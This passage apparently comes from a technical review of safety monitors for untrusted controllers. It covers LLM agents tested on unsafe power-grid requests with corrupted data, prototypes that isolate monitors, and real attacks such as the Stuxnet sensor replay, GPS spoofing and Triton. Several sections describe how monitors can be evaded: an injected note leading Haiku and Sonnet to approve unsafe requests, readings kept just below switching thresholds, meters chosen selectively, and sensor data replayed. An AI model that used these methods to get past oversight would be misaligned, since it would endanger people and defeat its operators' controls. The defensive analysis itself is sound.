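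A simple script that trusted the estimate approved every unsafe request under attack. Xia expected the agents to do the same, but they caused no violation in 174 decisions on such requests, even without a gate or instructions to check. They read smart meters in 89 to 100 percent of episodes, noticed voltages above the estimate, and reduced, refused or escalated the request.

A note in the data could weaken this habit. When the company managing the solar installations appeared to say that verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the installations making the request and none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none of the unsafe requests.

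Written instructions did not reliably help when the phase records were wrong. Without the gate's rules in the prompt, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus caused violations in 4, 1 and 0 of 23 unsafe requests. With the rules, they caused 1, 4 and 2, and these differences are small enough to be chance. A script that followed the written rules exactly caused six violations, because rules short enough for a prompt are cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

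When Xia applied the independent gate to the decisions the agents had made without instructions, the gate removed seven of the eight violations and added none. The agents were already cautious, though, and released only 68 to 76 percent of the power requested in safe cases. The trusting script combined with the gate released 96 percent but had a few more violations.

In a further trial, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. Calling it was voluntary in one version, and in the other the system carried out only actions the gate had approved. Haiku called it in 93 percent of the voluntary episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, which went from 10 to 12 in 164 unsafe requests for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet, differences that were again within chance. In nearly every case the gate had wrongly approved the action, usually because of a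 wrong phase record. For agents that already use a gate, its accuracy therefore matters more than whether it is compulsory. A script that never called the gate caused 72 violations in the voluntary version. The compulsory version prevented all of them but also blocked every safe request from that script.

These trials used one family of models and 50 cases per condition, and the adversary did not adapt its attacks to the agents' checks. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) reports worse results for much smaller models that investigate network attacks. One corrupted detector reduced accuracy to 64–72 percent for a model with seven billion parameters and to 50–54 percent for one with eight billion. With one or two corrupted detectors, the models gave the false label in at most 19 percent of cases and declined to answer more often than that. With three, they gave the false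 label in about half of the affected cases.

None of the agents had anything to gain from false data. An untrusted controller that earned more when the gate approved its requests might not look for contrary evidence, or might cite only meters in harmless places. The gate, not the agent, should therefore choose which meters to read, as Xia recommends. Sonnet's twelve readings show that this rule matters even for an agent with no such incentive.

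### Trust scores built from agents' messages

When several agents run a system together, a monitor might judge them by whether their messages make sense. *Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a trust score for mobile networks. The receiving agent works out what the sender should have concluded from the data available to it. The sender's weight rises with its stated confidence and falls with the gap between its message and the expected conclusion.

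One experiment tested the score on a cell where so many phones were trying to reconnect that ordinary data traffic collapsed. Four of five agents took the drop in traffic to mean that the cell was idle. The fifth tracked connection attempts and recognized the overload. The receiving agent, one of the four mistaken agents, gave the fifth a weight of 0.45 and the other three between 0.04 and 0.17, and it then chose the correct action in every trial. A rule that favoured agents with similar views would have ranked the correct agent last.

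In that test the measurements were accurate and the agents misread them. Al-Eryani tested the opposite case, in which the agents reason correctly from false measurements. He built a similar score for five simulated agents with overlapping sets of channels and ran his attack on the six-cell network. Every agent reported the right conclusion from the data it had, so the messages agreed with one another and with what the receivers expected. No agent's weight fell below 0.48, although the network was overloaded from step 16 and the deviation reached 35 times the limit. As a control, he made one agent's report simply wrong, and its weight fell from 1.00 to 0.02. The score worked as designed, but it measures consistency, which the attack had preserved.

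Al-Eryani concludes that a monitor that relies only on agents' messages and models of those agents can't tolerate even one false channel. This holds if the adversary may be able to falsify the data behind every message. If three agents each reported a different gauge and the adversary could reach only one gauge, the monitor could identify the true level as it does with three gauges of its own. The danger is that several messages may rely on data from the same source. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) credits Bara with a proof that software that receives only reports can't distinguish independent confirmation from copies of the same evidence.

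The result also doesn't cover the full design by Chergui and colleagues, because their agents have their own measurements as well as messages. Chergui and colleagues recommend that at least one agent in any closed loop where messages can circulate read hardware counters directly, and Al-Eryani agrees. In his network, a single counter would not determine the whole state, so the number and position of the counters would still need checking.

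## Prototypes: keeping the monitor's inputs out of the controller's reach

A direct reading from a counter or gauge is good evidence only if the controller can't alter it on the way to the monitor. When both run on the same ordinary computer, the controller often can, because it shares memory, device drivers and an operating system with the monitor. A controller with full rights on that computer could change a gauge reading from 9 m to 7 m before the monitor uses it.

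Engineers have built several prototypes to prevent this. In each, a small trusted part of the machine receives the sensor readings first. It keeps one copy for the monitor and passes another to the untrusted controller. The controller can change its own copy, but the monitor doesn't use that one.

### Five prototypes

The Secure System Simplex Architecture, described in *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012), runs the controller on a Linux computer and puts the trusted monitor, fallback and sensor connections on a separate chip. That chip is an FPGA, whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. The design was a response to Stuxnet, malware that had reprogrammed industrial controllers.

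Drones have little room for extra hardware. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a version that runs both sides on one processor, and *VirtualDrone* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2017) builds it into a quadcopter. The ordinary autopilot runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, while the monitor, the fallback and the sensor drivers run directly on the host. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) replaces the virtual machine with a container, which needs less computing power because it shares the host's operating-system kernel.

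*CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area that many processors already have. The processor blocks ordinary software from the memory and devices assigned to this area. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) presents a system designed for neural controllers. A hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware, divides one chip between a safe side and a side for the neural network.

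| Prototype | Threat assumed | Path of readings to the monitor | Test platform | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohan and colleagues | malicious code with full control of the main computer | sensors → microcontroller → FPGA | physical pendulum | changed timing detected within 5.7 µs |
| Yoon and colleagues | attacker with full control of the virtual machine | sensors → host | quadcopter in flight | switch after about 0.3 s without control |
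| Chen and colleagues | program that overloads shared resources | sensors → host | quadcopter in flight | at most 1 percentage point of extra processor load |
| Longari and colleagues | altered controller code, settings or output | sensors → car network → protected area | simulated car brakes, and a circuit board for the overhead | detection in 0.18–0.88 s; 27 or 502 µs added per cycle |
| Nesti and colleagues | faulty neural controller, or an intruder on its side | sensors → safe side | physical pendulum and rover | rover's safety stop triggered within 100 ms |

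### Can the controller write to the readings?

In VirtualDrone, only the host communicates with the sensors. It sends raw readings to the autopilot at fixed rates, 200 times a second for the motion sensor. Yoon and colleagues decided against giving the autopilot direct access as well, because a compromised autopilot could change a sensor's gain or sampling rate and the host would then get wrong values from a working sensor. The autopilot could also interrupt a measurement. The drone's compass needs a request, a 10-millisecond wait and then a read, so restarting it during the wait would spoil the host's reading.

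Nesti and colleagues enforce the same rule in their rover with two one-way memory buffers. The safe side can only write to the first, and the neural network's side can only read it. The second carries the network's commands back to the safe side. In S3A, the pendulum's sensor signals reach the FPGA without passing through the Linux computer.

CyFence is more exposed. Its protected area receives the readings before the brake controller does, but over the car's internal network, which Longari and colleagues assume is secure. Mohan and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers used weaknesses in such a network to take over almost any electronic unit in a car. If CyFence's untrusted software can send messages on the car's network, or get another unit to send them, it might be able to give its monitor false wheel speeds.

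Software isolation also depends on the program that enforces it. Yoon and colleagues trust their virtual-machine software completely, although they acknowledge that attackers have found flaws in such programs. Both drone teams used ordinary Linux as the host for convenience and recommend a verified operating system for real use. The safe side of the rover also runs Linux and ready-made sensor drivers, without internet access. The trusted parts of all three machines therefore contain a lot of unverified code.

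People on the ground also monitor a drone through the position reports it sends. An attacker who controls the autopilot could send them reports recorded on a normal flight. VirtualDrone's host guards against this by checking each outgoing report against its own GPS reading.

### Can it delay them?

A controller that can't change a reading may still be able to delay it, and Chen and colleagues showed how this can happen from inside an isolated container. They ran a program in the container that used the computer's memory as intensively as it could. The program couldn't access the sensors or the host's data, but it slowed the host's software because the processor cores share one path to memory. The drone drifted and crashed. The container held nothing else, so the trusted controller on the host must have been flying the drone. When the researchers limited the container's memory traffic, the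 drone wobbled and then steadied.

The hypervisor that Nesti and colleagues use can reserve memory capacity for each side. Their monitor also checks every 2 milliseconds whether a new command has arrived from the neural network, so a network that responds too slowly loses control of the plant. Each control cycle for the pendulum must finish within 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98. Isolation takes some of that time, which is one reason the researchers had to plan the timing of each task carefully. Passing data between the two sides is usually fast, and on the rover more than 99 percent of round trips took 10 microseconds or less.

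### Isolated code is not independent evidence

All five designs protect the monitor's code and its copy of the readings, but they don't help if the readings are false to begin with. If the controller filled the tank with the lighter liquid from the earlier example, an FPGA would deliver the pressure gauges' false readings to the monitor unaltered, and the monitor would leave the controller in charge.

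Yoon and colleagues say that VirtualDrone cannot handle physical manipulation of its sensors, such as fake GPS signals. This limitation affects their geofence, a function that keeps the drone out of forbidden areas. When the geofence ran as part of the autopilot, an attacker with full access turned it off and sent the drone into a no-fly zone. The researchers then moved it to the host, where the attacker can't turn it off. But it still gets the drone's position from GPS, so a false signal could lead the drone into the zone.

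Whether a controller could cause such an error without extra equipment depends on the sensor. The pendulum's sensors measure angles directly, so moving the pendulum changes the readings only by changing the true state. The answer is less clear for a drone's motion sensors. Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that sound at a sensor's resonant frequency, or electromagnetic interference, can disturb these sensors enough to crash a drone immediately. The controller sets the speed of the rotors, which shake the frame that carries the sensors, but neither drone team tested whether a controller could exploit this vibration.

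The brakes are more worrying. CyFence checks the wheel slip, the difference between the car's speed and the wheel's speed as a fraction of the car's speed. The car's speed is an estimate, which cars commonly derive from the wheels. If the brakes slow all four wheels together, such an estimate can fall too, keeping the calculated slip low while the car skids. Longari and colleagues take their speed estimate from earlier work and don't simulate any attacks meant to bias it.

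The rover's monitor and its neural network both use distances from the same lidar, which measures them with laser beams. The network's side also has a camera, but the monitor doesn't use it because poor light or perspective can distort distances estimated from images. That choice is sensible for accuracy, but it leaves the shared-evidence failure possible despite the hypervisor, because a lidar error can mislead both sides at once. For example, if a laser beam passes through a glass door, both would treat the way as clear.

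The monitor may also have no reading in the direction of the danger. The safe side reduces the lidar's output to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. That is enough for a rover that is only allowed to drive forwards. If engineers later allowed the controller to reverse, the rover could hit something behind it even though every reading was accurate.

Independent evidence must come from a measurement that the same cause can't disturb. Meng and colleagues' recovery system estimates a drone's orientation from its position, velocity, heading and rotor speeds when its motion sensors are under attack. The monitor can also have its own sensors. The Systems Engineering Research Center developed a drone monitor called Sentinel, and according to AFCEA, a defence electronics association, the package used in flight trials included sensors, processors and communication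 devices. Separate sensors help only if they respond differently to whatever the controller can do and there are enough of them to determine the state, or at least the quantities that safety depends on.

### What execution timing adds

A monitor can also watch the computer that runs the controller. Mohan and colleagues monitor the timing of the control software, because simple control software takes almost exactly the same time in every cycle. Malicious code needs time to run, so it changes that timing.

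In the prototype, the controller sent the FPGA a message when it started a calculation and another when it finished. A calculation normally took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds, and the FPGA accepted anything from 4.6 to 5.7. The FPGA also monitored the computer's idle periods, to catch malware that waited for the controller to finish before doing its own work. The researchers imitated malware by adding a loop of arithmetic to the controller, and even the shortest loop pushed the timing outside the accepted range.

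This was much faster than waiting for the plant to behave abnormally. When the researchers instead applied full voltage to drive the pendulum towards a fall, the ordinary Simplex check took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to react. (One of their tables gives 10 milliseconds, but five cycles at 50 a second take 100.) Each timing message took up only 0.05 microseconds on the controller's computer.

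The messages come from the computer under suspicion, so malware could pass the check by sending them at the right moments. Mohan and colleagues recognize this problem in a similar check that counts processor instructions, where malware could store normal counts and replay them. They suggest letting the trusted chip read the processor's counter directly.

Neural controllers make the timing check much less precise. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the time from sending the state to receiving the network's command varied between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. That range is more than 3,000 times as wide as the one the FPGA accepted in S3A. Extra code could run for milliseconds without the check detecting it. A real-time operating system and more predictable hardware would narrow the range, but much neural network software is designed for average speed rather than consistent timing.

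More importantly, timing can't reveal a controller that runs as designed but pursues the wrong objective. A neural network of fixed size performs the same number of operations whatever its weights, so a tank controller that has learned to choose the lighter liquid takes as long to calculate a command as one that hasn't. If it already behaved this way when engineers recorded its normal timing, the reference includes that behaviour. The check can show that the installed program has changed, but not that the original was safe.

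Other checks on the computer have the same limit. VirtualDrone's host regularly compares a critical table in the virtual machine's operating system with a copy made at startup. The comparison detected a known piece of malware that hides by altering the table, but a badly trained autopilot can be unsafe without altering it.

CyFence checks behaviour instead. It calculates a band around the controller's target value that narrows over time:

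$$\text{target} \pm e^{-\omega_n \xi t}$$

Here ω_n and ξ describe how quickly and how smoothly the properly working system settles. If the wheel slip leaves the band, a backup controller takes over. This check can catch a wrong objective as well as malicious code if engineers know the right target in advance. For the brakes in the simulation, that target is a slip of 0.12. No such band exists for a tank controller that may choose any level under 8 m, because it has no single right target.

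For such a controller, the ordinary check on the plant's state is the main defence, and it covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Mohan and colleagues point out that Stuxnet damaged motors by running them too fast and then too slowly. A Simplex monitor that didn't check motor speed would have let this continue.

### What a testbed can show

The tests show that these implementations work against the faults the researchers injected. Yoon and colleagues stopped the autopilot in mid-flight, and in another test they made one of its control settings 180 times too large. The host regained control both times. Nesti and colleagues drove their rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and the monitor slowed and stopped it in time. These tests matter because a design that is correct on paper may still fail if messages arrive late or if the fallback can't recover the machine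 from the state it was in at the handover.

The same tests give much less information about an adversary that adapts. VirtualDrone's monitor takes over only after the errors in the drone's orientation or rotation exceed a threshold three times in a row, and the researchers set the threshold using a pilot's most extreme manoeuvres. Stopping the autopilot produces large errors within a fraction of a second, but a controller that knew the rule could keep the errors just below the threshold, or let them exceed it no more than twice in a row.

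Longari and colleagues' results show how detection depends on the size of the change. Their simulated car braked from 35 to 5 m/s:

| Target slip | Detection time | Extra stopping distance without CyFence | Extra stopping distance with CyFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 s | 27.8 m | 1.0 m |
| 0.5 | 0.29 s | 9.0 m | 1.3 m |
| 0.1 | 0.88 s | 0.8 m | 0.7 m |

Tampering that never takes the slip outside the band goes undetected. Longari and colleagues regard this as harmless because the brakes still work properly inside the band. The last row supports their view for this plant, since the smallest change did little damage even without protection. But the argument relies on the slip being accurate, so it doesn't cover a controller that can bias the speed estimate.

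The monitor in Nesti and colleagues' pendulum study has a subtler gap, because it checks the current state rather than the state that the next command will produce. It calculates an instability index from the state, where any value below 1 means that the fallback can recover the pendulum. It switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control once the index falls below 0.1. A bad command near the boundary could therefore carry the pendulum too far before the monitor reacts. The researchers left out the check on the next state to save computing time. They argue that the true recoverable set is considerably larger than their estimate of it, and that no such failure occurred in their experiments. That is reasonable evidence about a controller that makes occasional mistakes, but an optimizing controller might search for a command that exploits the gap.

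Their simulated attack on the rover was also mild. It doubled the neural network's speed commands, and the monitor limited them near walls. Nesti and colleagues concede that this may not count as a proper cyberattack. By contrast, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *VIMU* that the latest attacks on robotic vehicles exploit the characteristics of both sensors and detectors to avoid detection.

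A more demanding test would give an adversary the monitor's rules and thresholds and let it search for commands that lead to an unsafe state without triggering a switch. Separate instruments that neither the controller nor the monitor can reach would have to record the true state. Even then, a failed search would not prove that no such commands exist.

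## Deployed systems: protection functions that were fed false readings

The prototypes' own designers staged the attacks on them, but in working plants and aircraft, outsiders have falsified the inputs to protection functions or altered the functions themselves. Three well-documented cases differ in what inputs the protection functions received and how they responded.

| Case | What the protection received | What was true | What it did |
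|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet's pressure attack on an enrichment plant, as designed | a recording of normal operation | closed valves and rising pressure | kept running, but its commands had no effect |
| False satellite signals near conflict zones | a wrong position for the aircraft | usually a safe height | told the crew to pull up |
| Triton's intrusion at a petrochemical plant | accurate readings, as far as anyone has reported | a safety controller with altered code | shut the plant down when an internal check failed |

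### Stuxnet: a replay inside the protection system

Stuxnet attacked the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Its best-known version changed their speed, but an earlier version targeted the system that protected them. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) used the malware's code and footage of the plant to work out how that system operated. The centrifuges broke so often that the plant had to keep running when some failed. When sensors detected vibration in a centrifuge, the Cascade Protection System closed three valves to isolate it. Each isolation raised the gas pressure in the rest of that centrifuge's stage, a group of centrifuges that share piping. Every stage therefore had an exhaust valve that opened when the pressure passed a set limit.

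One industrial controller ran this system for up to 984 centrifuges. Langner's *417 attack code doing the man in the middle on the PLC* (2010) explains that the program on such a controller usually reads a stored image of its inputs instead of the electrical signals themselves, which keeps the values consistent within each calculation. The malware placed itself between the signals and the program, and it passed everything on correctly until the attack began.

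*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reconstructs the attack for the security company Symantec. The malware waited about a month for steady operation, then recorded the inputs 21 times, one second apart. It replayed these recordings while it closed the valves on most of the centrifuges, so that gas kept flowing in but couldn't get out. This phase ended when the pressure near the feed point exceeded five times its expected value or after a time limit of up to about two hours. Towards the end, the malware spent seven minutes blocking all attempts to change a valve.

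According to Langner, the recording reached the protection program, any software alarms and the operators' screens. The protection program kept running, but its commands no longer reached the valves. A record of those commands would not have exposed the attack, because it would have listed commands that no valve carried out. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* adds that the malware intercepted the outputs in a way that hid its own commands from operators.

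A check for repetition might have worked better, because the 21-second recording would play more than 300 times in two hours, and real sensor noise doesn't repeat so exactly. Watermarking, described earlier, adds a secret signal to the commands and is also meant to detect replays like this one, but the check would have to run outside the infected controller.

The replay did not reach the separate pressure controllers, one for each stage, which read the pressure sensors and operated the exhaust valves. Langner concludes, "with some uncertainty left", that the malware overwrote the sensor calibration in these controllers. They would then have treated any pressure as normal and kept the exhaust valves shut. The pressure controllers were not independent safeguards, because the infected controller could change their settings.

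Symantec's analysts believe that these valves controlled the flow through each stage or the whole cascade, whereas Langner identifies the first fifteen as relief valves, partly from footage of a control-room screen. The malware also disabled the plant's pressure relief only if Langner's interpretation is correct.

Langner and Symantec both found that the later version of Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, halted the legitimate program on a different set of controllers, which governed rotor speed. Many accounts wrongly attribute the replay to this version. One attack raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. The next, about a month later, slowed the rotors almost to a stop and sped them up again. A display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last normal value, because the program that updated it had been halted.

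The attackers left the Cascade Protection System working during these runs, so it could still isolate centrifuges as they broke. Langner notes that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the speed change if they had taken off their ear protection. A microphone there would have given a monitor a trusted channel for detecting the change.

Stuxnet is the closest known case of malicious control code hiding a plant's state from its own safeguards. The evidence is the code itself, which shows what its designers intended. No public count of infected controllers exists, and McDonald and colleagues say it is unclear whether the pressure attack ever succeeded.

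### Airliners: false positions and terrain warnings

An airliner's terrain-warning system is a monitor whose fallback is the crew's pull-up manoeuvre. Part of the system uses a radio altimeter to measure height above the ground directly below. A look-ahead function takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, usually GPS, and compares the path ahead with a stored terrain map.

Militaries broadcast counterfeit satellite signals, a practice called spoofing, to ward off drones and missiles. The real signals are weak after travelling more than 20,000 km, so the counterfeit ones easily overpower them. The aircraft's receiver then passes a false position to other systems. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation*, a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, warns that false satellite data can override more robust sensors. An inertial navigation unit,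 for example, calculates position from the aircraft's own motion. If software keeps correcting the unit from GPS, it can no longer serve as an independent check on the GPS position.

The look-ahead function then gives a false "pull up" call if the false position is near high ground, and may give no warning of a real mountain if the false position is over the sea. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, lists both false and missing "pull up" calls. A false call is obvious to a crew at cruising altitude, but they won't notice a missing one unless something else alerts them to the mountain.

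Tong and Churchill (2024) report in the *Wall Street Journal* that a Boeing 777 received a false "pull up" alert over Pakistan at 32,000 feet, which is higher than any mountain on Earth.

A December 2025 incident near Bacău, Romania, is harder to interpret. BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a notice from the French accident investigators, summarizes preliminary Romanian data. Both GPS units reported faults several times during the descent. The aircraft ended up about 4 nautical miles to the right of the radio beam to the runway, although the navigation system indicated high accuracy. As the crew tried to rejoin the beam, a terrain warning sounded. They climbed away and later landed with radar guidance. The Romanian newspaper Deșteptarea reports that the airline's own inquiry pointed to spoofing. The preliminary data don't establish that the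 warning was false, because an aircraft that far off course may have been too close to the ground. But the accuracy indication was clearly misleading, which shows that such an indication, like a small residual, doesn't prove that the position is correct.

### How often it happens, and how crews respond

No one has published a rate of false terrain warnings, and IATA says an analysis of them has only been proposed. Other figures cover interference more broadly. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, put the number of spoofing incidents in 2025 at about 6,000, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which summarizes an *Aviation Week* article. The article also cites a belief that spoofing is 50 times more frequent than reported, which would mean about 300,000 incidents.

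A researcher who tracks interference says in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) that it affects around 900 flights a day, or about 330,000 a year. The two totals are close, but they don't confirm each other, because interference includes jamming, which blocks the signal without falsifying it. IATA's recorded flight data also concern lost signals, which rose from 28 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56 in 2024 and a provisional 57 in 2025.

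A crew at cruising altitude can reasonably ignore a terrain warning that cannot be true. FAA's *GPS Interference*, a briefing from the US regulator, lets pilots either ignore alerts or follow the checklists and fly the mandatory escape manoeuvre. It notes that pilots can't mute the spoken warnings. Repeated warnings therefore give the crew a reason to turn off the function that produces them. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), whose members included air traffic controllers, regulators and aircraft manufacturers, recommends inhibiting the look-ahead function to prevent false alerts in cruise, if the procedure is approved. An airline pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes use the terrain inhibit switch to do this. The radio-altimeter warnings normally remain active, but they give less notice of a steep mountainside.

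The problem can continue after the aircraft leaves the affected area. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup named degraded terrain warning as its greatest safety concern because the system does not work correctly after spoofing, even when GPS returns. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An aircraft could therefore begin its approach with the look-ahead function still wrong or switched off.

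False alarms also affect how pilots respond to later warnings. The Guardian reports that one long-haul pilot, prepared for false warnings, took no action when the system warned of mountains ahead. The aircraft was at a safe altitude, so the decision was correct. But a pilot who has correctly ignored many false warnings may also ignore a real one.

Obeying a false warning also carries risks, so an attacker who can force a system into its fallback can create a different danger, as with the tank. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) reports that some false alerts resulted in steep, uncoordinated climbs. Aircraft systems also give "pull up" alerts priority over traffic alerts, so a crew responding to a false one might climb towards another aircraft.

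In July 2026 EASA did not consider the interference an unsafe condition that would justify mandatory action. Its recommendations rely largely on independent channels. It advises crews to check their position against ground-based radio aids and compare GPS time with another clock, and airlines to make sure that backup systems do not depend on satellite navigation.

### Triton: accurate readings and an altered monitor

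In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were separate from the ordinary control system and would shut the process down if a reading became dangerous. The intruders' malware, Triton, added code to a controller's memory that could have let them change how the controller responded to readings, without needing to falsify the readings themselves. In the tank example, this would be like raising the monitor's trigger from 8 m to 12 m, so that the tank would overflow even if every gauge was accurate.

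The security firm FireEye, which investigated the incident, reported that a failed internal check revealed the intrusion. The controllers run the same program on redundant processors and compare them. When a comparison failed in August 2017, the controllers shut the process down, and the owner began an investigation. An earlier shutdown that June had looked like an equipment fault. Investigators never publicly established what the intruders meant to do. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but it had been left in the position that allowed changes.

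Secure estimation does not protect against this attack because it assumes that the monitor runs as designed. Isolating the monitor's code, as in the hardware prototypes, addresses the attack.

### How the deceptions came to light

Neither version of Stuxnet was discovered through the plant's readings. An anti-virus company found the later version in 2010, after Stuxnet's designers had added Windows exploits that made it spread and made it easier to notice. Someone had submitted the early version to a malware-scanning service in 2007, but researchers did not identify it until about six years later. Langner believes they might never have found it without the later version. Triton was discovered because it caused a shutdown. Aircrews can recognize a false terrain warning when their altimeter or the view outside contradicts it.

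These cases show that attackers have targeted protection functions in service and that false inputs can set off terrain warnings. They cannot show how often deception goes unnoticed, because people can report only the deceptions they discover. The six-year delay with Stuxnet is a reason not to infer from the few known cases that such attacks are rare. Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack.

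People designed the deception in every case, though the false terrain warnings in airliners were a side effect of signals meant for drones and missiles. No controller in these cases learned to hide danger while pursuing ordinary performance.

### What the process industry requires

The process industry has long dealt with a related problem, in which one accidental fault both upsets a plant and disables its protection. A stuck gauge on the tank would do this if the controller and the monitor both relied on it, as in the shared-evidence failures described earlier.

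IEC 61511, the industry's international standard for automatic safety systems, requires designers to make the ordinary control system separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety functions, unless the control system is itself built to the standard. The two systems may still share a sensor if designers can show that a failure of ordinary control won't disable the protection. If a failure of the sensor itself would both create the danger and disable the response, as with the stuck gauge, the systems may share it only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Designers commonly wire a shared sensor to the safety system first and pass a copy of the reading to the ordinary controller, much as the hardware prototypes do.

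The protection system at Natanz would have done badly by this standard, although it was there mainly to protect equipment. The exhaust valves also relieved excess pressure during normal production, so the same equipment was used for both routine operation and protection. The malware could disable the pressure controllers through the same data link that the main controller used to adjust them.

The standard also requires an assessment of common causes, meaning single events that could defeat several layers of protection. Designers have to consider whether the layers are independent and physically separate, and whether they use different kinds of equipment. Engineers often put a number on this with the beta factor β, the fraction of a device's failures that also affect its twin. If each of two gauges has a probability *p* of missing a high level, the probability that both miss it is about

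$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx (1-\beta)^2p^2 + \beta p$$

With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the result is about 0.0006, compared with 0.0001 if the gauges were fully independent. Shared causes account for 0.0005 of it, so a third gauge of the same kind would help very little. A float that works on a different principle would help more because it would lower β.

These numbers describe accidental failures. If an untrusted controller can make every pressure gauge misread at once, as with the lighter liquid, β is effectively 1 for that cause. Past failure rates are then a poor guide to *p*, because *p* depends on the controller's incentives.

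The method of looking for shared causes still applies. Since 2016 the standard has also required a security risk assessment, which should cover intruders like those behind Triton. For an untrusted controller, designers would also have to check whether any command it may give could change a sensor's reading without an equal change in the quantity the sensor measures.
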